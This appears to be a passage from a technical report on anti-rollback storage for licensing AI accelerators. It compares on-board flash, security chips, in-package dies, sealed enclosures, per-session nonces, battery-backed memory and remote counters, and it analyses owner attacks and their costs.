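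The same security processor manages settings such as memory error correction, confidential computing and the sharing of one GPU among several virtual machines. Each setting has an active value for the current session and a persistent value, which the GPU stores in a memory called InfoROM and applies when it restarts. Current accelerators therefore have access to some rewritable non-volatile memory, probably in a separate chip because their manufacturing process has no embedded flash. The Linux kernel documentation does not give the memory's location or size.

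The documentation also does not mention any protection against restoring old InfoROM contents. Most of these settings hardly need it, since an owner gains nothing by restoring an old error-correction setting, but a license number in the same memory would. If InfoROM is ordinary flash, a firmware update could store the number there, but the owner could restore an earlier copy.

The internal security processor would be a good place to check licenses on a future GPU, because it runs before any replaceable firmware. On existing GPUs, the processor's start-up code cannot change, so the check would have to be in the firmware this code verifies, as in Petrie's proposal. Whether that firmware could keep a license number safe depends on spare capacity that Nvidia has not described. Winbond lists AI servers among the intended uses of its flash with protected counters, but this does not show that any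 accelerator uses this flash.

### Four places to put the memory

A designer of a new accelerator has more choice. The memory can be an ordinary component on the board, part of a standard security chip, a second die in the accelerator's package, or flash inside a sealed enclosure.

| Placement | Added parts | Exposed link | If the memory is missing or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the board | None, if flash with a counter replaces the existing flash chip | Wires on the board | Accelerator stops until an authorized repairer pairs a new chip |
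| Standard security chip | One chip, unless the board already has a suitable one | Wires on the board | The same |
| Second die in the package | One small die | Short connections inside the package | Accelerator stops permanently unless the package has a spare |
| Sealed enclosure | Flash, enclosure and power filter | Power and data lines that enter the enclosure | Accelerator stops until an authorized workshop opens and reseals it |

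In all four cases, the accelerator should stop if it cannot confirm the count. Removing the memory then gains the owner nothing.

#### On the board

Flash with a protected counter is the cheapest option, because the board needs a flash chip anyway, but it is also the easiest for the owner to reach. The owner might unsolder the used chip and fit a new one whose counter is at 0, but the new chip could not sign valid replies because it does not have the accelerator's key.

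This protection fails if the accelerator automatically gives its key to any blank chip. The owner could then get a new allowance for the price of a flash chip. They could also record the key, which crosses the wires unencrypted during pairing. OP-TEE warns about this exposure and recommends writing the key in a secure factory. In *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)*, the SD Association similarly expects manufacturers to use the feature mainly in products that pair a specific card with a specific device.

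Flash chips do sometimes fail, however, and scrapping an accelerator because of one would be expensive. The accelerator could allow a limited number of replacements by counting its pairings in OTP memory. A repair would go as follows:

1. An authorized repairer fits a new flash chip and writes a new key to it. (The accelerator can derive this key from a secret on its die and the new pairing number.)
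2. The regulator signs a permission that names the accelerator, the new pairing number and a starting total.
3. The accelerator checks the permission and sets one more OTP bit to record the new pairing.
4. From then on, it adds the starting total to the count in the new chip.

The old flash chip and any earlier permission no longer work, because they belong to an earlier pairing number. The regulator cannot read the last count from a broken chip, so it would have to assume that the owner had used every licensed hour. An owner who destroyed the chip on purpose would then gain nothing. The flash chip counts everything except replacements, so each repair uses only one OTP bit, or three with extra copies. Even the tens of spare fuse bits that Petrie expects on existing chips would allow several repairs.

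#### In a standard security chip

A standard security chip can hold both the counter and the key in circuits designed to resist attack. For example, Microchip's *ATAES132A 32K AES Serial EEPROM Complete Data Sheet* lists 16 monotonic counters and space for sixteen 128-bit keys. On a board like the H100's, the existing security chip might be able to do this, which would avoid an extra part.

The wires to the security chip are as exposed as those to an ordinary flash chip, so the accelerator still has to authenticate every reply. This is true even if the security chip checks the licenses itself, because its decision has to reach the accelerator as a message. The owner could record an old approval and replay it unless the message contained a fresh nonce.

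A failed security chip raises the same pairing problem as a failed flash chip. If the security chip also checks the board's firmware, its failure may stop the whole board from working. A security chip protects the shared key better than ordinary flash does, but this helps little if the accelerator's copy of the key is easier to read.

#### As a second die in the package

An accelerator package already contains several dies, including stacks of fast working memory. A designer could add a small flash die made on an older process and connect it to the accelerator inside the package. To reach the connection, the owner would have to open the package without damaging an expensive accelerator.

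Package makers can buy flash as bare dies. Winbond offers one of its flash models as "known good dies", which are tested before packaging, though that model has no protected counter. The testing matters because one bad flash die could waste a whole accelerator. Even inside a shared package, the flash and logic dies should use authenticated messages, because a skilled attacker may be able to open the package and the protocol takes little circuitry.

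Heat is also a problem, because flash loses its charge faster as it gets hotter. Winbond rates its 2018 counter chip for −40 to 85 °C. A die beside a busy accelerator might get hotter than that, so the designer might need a flash process qualified for cars. Any data written before the package is soldered would also have to survive the heat of soldering.

A die inside the package is hard to replace, so if the flash fails, the owner loses the whole accelerator. A second flash die would reduce this risk, and the accelerator could store the count in both. It would have to use the higher of the two values, so that an owner who blocked writes to one die could not lower the count. If one die stopped responding, the accelerator would need to record this permanently. Otherwise, the owner could disconnect the up-to-date die and reconnect one with an older count.

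#### In a sealed enclosure

O'Gara and colleagues (2025) suggest another arrangement, with the flash inside a secure enclosure and a filter on its power supply. The enclosure keeps the owner away from the flash and the wires that connect it to the accelerator. The filter smooths out sudden voltage changes, which the owner might otherwise use to disrupt a write.

Ordinary flash would be enough if the enclosure were perfect, because the owner could never restore an old copy. In practice the designer should also use a protected counter, so that one hole in the enclosure does not expose the count. A filter cannot keep the power on after the owner disconnects the supply, so the accelerator still has to count use in advance or store enough charge to save the last value.

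Enclosing the whole accelerator is the option that adds the most hardware. The enclosure has to let out several hundred watts of heat and let in power and data lines, and each opening needs protection. But it could also protect other parts of the licensing system, such as the circuits that check signatures.

Repairs would also be harder. A workshop that opens the enclosure to replace a fan or a flash chip could restore an old copy of the record, so the regulator would have to trust the workshop or inspect its work. The accelerator should be able to detect an unauthorized opening. If the enclosure responded by erasing the key that the accelerator shares with the flash, the accelerator would stop, and the owner would need a new pairing before it could run again.

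## Designs that store little or nothing on the chip

A chip does not have to keep a record of old licenses if each license can work only once. It can begin every session with an allowance of zero, generate a random number, and accept only a license that the regulator has signed for that number. A power cut erases both the number and the allowance, so a saved license no longer works. The owner has no stored count to roll back, but needs a new license every time the chip starts.

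### One random number per license

Petrie suggested this method in the firmware proposal as a fallback for chips without secure memory. It became the main method in Petrie's later design for embedded off-switches. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The chip powers on, sets its allowance to 0 and generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a license that contains the nonce and an amount of work.
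4. The chip checks the signature and compares the nonce in the license with its own. If both are right, it adds the amount to its allowance and generates a new nonce for the next license.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero the chip stops.

If the owner saves Monday's license and reloads it after a restart on Tuesday, the signature is still valid, but the chip now has a different nonce and rejects the license. The chip does not have to write anything before it starts work, so the owner cannot interfere by withholding a write voltage.

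The owner also cannot collect licenses for later sessions, because the regulator cannot sign a nonce that does not exist yet. The owner could still build up a large allowance by loading many licenses in one session, so the regulator would have to limit how many it issued at a time.

### Thousands of small circuits

Petrie's off-switch design spreads thousands of security blocks across the accelerator so that an attacker has no single licensing circuit to target. Each block has its own random number generator, allowance and signature checker. It also performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. A block without an allowance stops doing its task, and the computation goes wrong. To use the chip without licenses, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

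The public key is part of the chip's layout, so the blocks contain no secrets and need no fuses. Most of each block is the signature checker, which takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator needs only about 70 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

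The share of the die's area could be somewhat larger, because memory packs transistors more tightly than logic does. Petrie also expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout, and wants auditors to confirm that every data path passes through several of them.

### How random the numbers have to be

If a nonce repeats, the owner can reuse the license that went with it. Suppose the regulator has issued N licenses and a nonce has b bits, with every value equally likely. The chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is then about

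p = N / 2ᵇ

Petrie takes N to be 36 trillion, the number of licenses for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, at two licenses per block per day for five years. Petrie's footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make the total ten times smaller. With 128 bits, p is 3.6 × 10¹³ divided by 3.4 × 10³⁸, or about 10⁻²⁵.

A generator can produce 128-bit nonces that have far fewer than 128 bits of randomness. If it only ever produces 2⁶⁴ different values, the nonce has 64 effective bits.

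| Effective bits | Possible values | Chance that a new nonce matches an old one |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 10²⁵ |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 500,000 |
| 48 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 8 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | Almost certain |

With 64 effective bits, an attacker who had saved every license and could get a new nonce from a block every second would unlock that block about once every six days. The accelerator would probably still be unusable, because the attacker would need most of its blocks unlocked at the same time. With 48 bits, unlocking each block would take a few seconds.

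The design therefore depends on the random number generator. Petrie proposes a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Electrical noise makes the timing of the flips slightly irregular, and the circuit turns this irregularity into random bits. But the owner controls the chip's voltage and temperature, which affect the timing. In the worst case, a faulty or manipulated generator would produce the same nonce after every restart, and one license would work forever. The block could not detect the repetition, because it would no longer hold the earlier nonce. To counter this, Petrie proposes combining several sources with XOR, which gives an unpredictable result as long as one independent source is unpredictable.

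The regulator could detect a weakness shared by all the chips by looking for repeated nonces. In Petrie's example it would receive 20 billion nonces a day. If they had only 64 effective bits, it should see about 11 repeats on the first day, whereas with 128 it should see none in five years. This check would not catch an owner who manipulated one chip and then stopped asking for licenses.

Adding the chip's ID to each license would also help, because an attacker could then reuse only licenses issued for that chip. With 64 effective bits, the chance of a match would fall from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 500 billion.

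### Why the blocks do not count with antifuses

Petrie's variant that builds each nonce from a license count stored in antifuses needs no random numbers, but it needs far more storage. Issuing a license every day for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses per block, or 20 million for 10,000 blocks. That is 122 times the capacity of eMemory's largest 3-nanometer memory block. At the density of Intel's 14-nanometer fuses, the bits would cover about 33 square millimeters. On an 800-square-millimeter die, the blocks' logic would take up only about 4 square millimeters.

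If all the blocks shared one counter, 2,000 bits would be enough, but an attacker who stopped that counter would defeat every block. Petrie instead suggests mixing several kinds of block, whose storage needs differ widely, on each chip so that no one weakness affects them all.

| Kind of block | Permanent bits per block | Bits for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Random nonce, public key in the layout | None | None |
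| Counted nonce, public key in the layout | About 2,000, plus an ID | 20 million |
| Random nonce, shared secret key | 256 | 2.6 million |
| Random nonce, no cryptography | 10,000 | 100 million |

The version without cryptography guards against someone breaking the signature scheme, perhaps with a quantum computer. The block and the regulator hold the same 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid license has to contain those 50. After 100 monthly licenses, an attacker may have seen half of the secret, and would then know about 25 of the bits in the next license. Petrie estimates that guessing the other 25 would take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

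This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the attacker can get a new nonce after each failure, and some nonces select mostly bits the attacker has already seen. The attacker knows each bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time, so the chance of getting it right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or 1 in 1.8 million, so the attack would take about 20 days at one attempt per second. Every block has its own secret, but the attacker could work on many blocks at once.

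### What forgetting costs

Every restart requires an exchange with the regulator, so a data center that loses power cannot resume work until its owner has sent out new nonces and received licenses for them. If the regulator is offline or has lost its signing keys, the accelerators stay off.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop the accelerators at once. If the connection stays down, the owner could send the nonces by satellite or carry them on a storage device. Keeping backup copies of the signing keys in different places would protect against their loss. However, longer licenses help only while the accelerators have power. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, the accelerators lose any time left on their licenses, and only a backup route such as the satellite link or storage device can restore service. Longer licenses also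 delay any shutdown that the regulator orders.

Petrie's 36 trillion licenses over five years would require the regulator to produce about 230,000 signatures per second. The regulator could reduce this by signing one hash that covers all 10,000 nonces from a chip. Each block would then use about 14 extra hashes to check that its own nonce was included.

Some owners may object to sending out the nonces at all. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, which is enough for some 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the total would be 160 kilobytes. A data center that has no network connection for security reasons would have to let this data out regularly. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an inspector could not tell whether they concealed stolen information.

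The chip also keeps no record of its lifetime use. The regulator knows how much work it has licensed, which sets an upper limit on how much the chip has done. It does not know how much of the allowance the owner lost in power cuts. This hardly matters if the regulator only wants to be able to turn chips off, since it can replace a lost allowance for free. It does matter if the regulator rations computing, because it cannot tell whether an owner who asks for a replacement really lost power.

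### What the chip must still remember

The minimum firmware version still needs permanent storage. In designs where firmware checks the licenses, the chip has to reject firmware older than the minimum before it has contacted anyone, so the minimum must be stored on the die. Security blocks are less exposed to rollback because their checks are built into the circuits, where firmware cannot change them. But the accelerator's other firmware can still have security flaws, and Petrie points out that a chip can keep running a flawed release for as long as its owner does not raise the minimum.

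The chip's identity is just as necessary. A nonce ties a license to one chip for one session, so the owner cannot use the same license on a thousand chips. But the nonce is a random number and does not show which chip generated it. Someone with a smuggled accelerator could pass its nonces to an approved company, which could submit them as its own. The regulator could limit the number of licenses per company, but to detect the fraud it needs each request to be signed with a key unique to a registered chip. The secret behind that key has to last for the life of the chip.

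Both can go in fuses. Forgetting removes only the license number and the usage meter from the chip's permanent memory.

### A battery for ordinary memory

SRAM is available on every logic process and keeps its contents as long as it has power, so a small battery can preserve part of it through a power cut. AMD's *Battery-Backed RAM Key* (2026) describes this arrangement in Versal, a family of reprogrammable chips, where the SRAM holds a 256-bit encryption key. When the main supply goes off, the chip automatically switches this memory to a separate battery pin. It can also erase the key if it detects tampering. The same chips have 256 eFuses as a permanent alternative, according to AMD's *eFUSE Key* (2026).

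The memory needs very little current. On a board for a related AMD chip, the battery is a rechargeable 1.5-volt button cell, and the chip draws at most 150 nanoamperes from it when the board is off (AMD's *Encryption Key Battery Backup Circuit* (2022)). Assuming the cell holds 2.5 milliampere-hours, it would last almost two years without recharging.

Versal uses the memory for a key, but the same approach works for a count. NXP's *MCUXpresso SDK API Reference Manual* describes a block with a battery-backed monotonic counter, a clock and storage for keys. But the owner can reach the battery. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that removing a computer's BIOS battery deleted all of its Intel SGX counters. If an accelerator treated an erased counter as a new one, its owner could reset the count to zero by removing the battery.

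NXP's counter has a partial remedy for battery failure. Some of its highest bits, called "era bits", are typically connected to fuses, according to *Struct Lpsmcmr*, part of the documentation for the open-source software project Embassy. If the battery fails and the other bits return to 0, blowing one more fuse can make the full count higher than any earlier one. The counter therefore uses one permanent bit per battery failure instead of one per step.

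A licensed accelerator could avoid even this by storing its remaining allowance instead of its past use. If the battery failed, the allowance would be zero, and the owner would have to request a license for a new nonce. SRAM can contain random values when power returns, so the chip would have to clear it after a battery failure and use check bits to detect a battery that had only weakened. The owner would then keep the unused allowance through an ordinary power cut but gain nothing by removing the battery.

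Battery-backed memory works better for one central meter than for thousands of security blocks. If each of 10,000 blocks kept a 50-bit allowance, the chip would need about 2,000 times as much of this memory as AMD's key does. If the current rose in proportion, the same battery would last about eight hours, which is enough for a short power cut but not for a chip in storage.

### A count kept by other machines

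The memory can also be in other machines that stay on. The problem is common in cloud computing. *CVM-Store* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines, which a processor protects from the company that runs the server, have no monotonic counters and must rely on an outside party to tell them whether their data is current.

In ROTE, processors in a group keep counts for one another. When a program raises its count, its machine sends the new value to the others, checks that they have stored it, and then saves its own record. After a restart, the machine gets the latest value from the others and rejects any older record. Matetic and colleagues measured updates at 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, much faster than updates to the TPM and SGX counters.

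The size of the group depends on how many machines may fail. To tolerate f machines that an attacker controls and u that do not answer, ROTE needs

n = f + 2u + 1

A machine waits for n − u = f + u + 1 replies. Any two sets of that size share at least f + 1 machines, so at least one machine that the attacker does not control has seen the latest count. With f = u = 1, the group has four machines, and a machine waits for three replies. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog about distributed computing, points out that the attacker's machines may also refuse to answer. In that case u must be at least f, so the group needs at least 3f + 1 machines.

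The helpers can lose their own memory too, and rebuilding it is harder than it looks. Suppose machines A, B and C all hold a count of 36 hours, and an accelerator raises it to 60:

1. C stores 60 and confirms it. C then restarts and loses its memory.
2. C asks A and B for the count. The new value has not reached them yet, so C goes back to 36.
3. B receives 60 and confirms it. The accelerator now has two confirmations out of three and carries on.
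4. The accelerator restarts and asks A and C. Both answer 36.

*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce a system called TEE-REX. Each machine takes a higher incarnation number every time it restarts, and it tells the others this number while it rebuilds its memory. B's confirmation would therefore include C's new number. The accelerator would detect that C had restarted since confirming and would ask C again.

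TEE-REX needs d + c + 1 machines, where d is the number that may fail permanently and c, which is at least d, is the total number that may crash, including those that restart. With five machines, three can crash, one of them permanently. The system still works if more crash, as long as the crashes are far enough apart. If any number of machines lose their memory or revert to old data, the group may stop responding, but it won't accept an old count. Keshavarzi and colleagues add that ROTE can also stall, because it has to reach the same machines twice in a row.

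*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) protects a whole disk in a similar way by copying every write to backup machines. It slowed most of the test programs by no more than 19 percent. Only writes that a program marks as urgent wait for the backups, so a usage meter would have to mark every update as urgent. Otherwise the owner could cut the power before the latest update left the machine.

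| System | Machines | What it can withstand | If every machine restarts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | f + 2u + 1 | f under an attacker's control and u not answering | The counts can return to their starting values |
| TEE-REX | d + c + 1 | d permanent failures; any number with old data | It stops |
| ROLLBACCINE | f + 1 to 2f + 1 | Recovers from f failures; detects any number with old data | It stops |

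The last column matters most for licensing, because the owner of a data center can turn off every machine in it. A group made up of the owner's accelerators would therefore either lose the count or stop. To restart a stopped group safely, someone outside has to confirm which machines belong to it, and ROLLBACCINE uses a separate service for this. TEE-REX and ROLLBACCINE assume that an attacker cannot break into the protected part of a processor, and Chu and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks, which an owner with access to the machines could try.

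Like a counter on the chip, a remote counter should increase before the work starts. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in an earlier system that limits how much a study can reveal about the people in a medical database. That system checked the limit only before releasing a result, so an attacker could restore old data, run the same computation many times and learn about the people from how long it took. The new design checks the limit before the computation starts.

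For a licensed accelerator, the simplest place to store the count off the chip is probably the regulator's database. If the chip has to request a license at every start, the regulator can include the chip's last recorded total in the signed message that grants the license. The chip would report a higher total before each further block of work, so the owner could not reset the count or hide any use by cutting power to the chip or the whole data center. This design needs a connection at start-up and while the chip runs, but no rewritable memory on the die.
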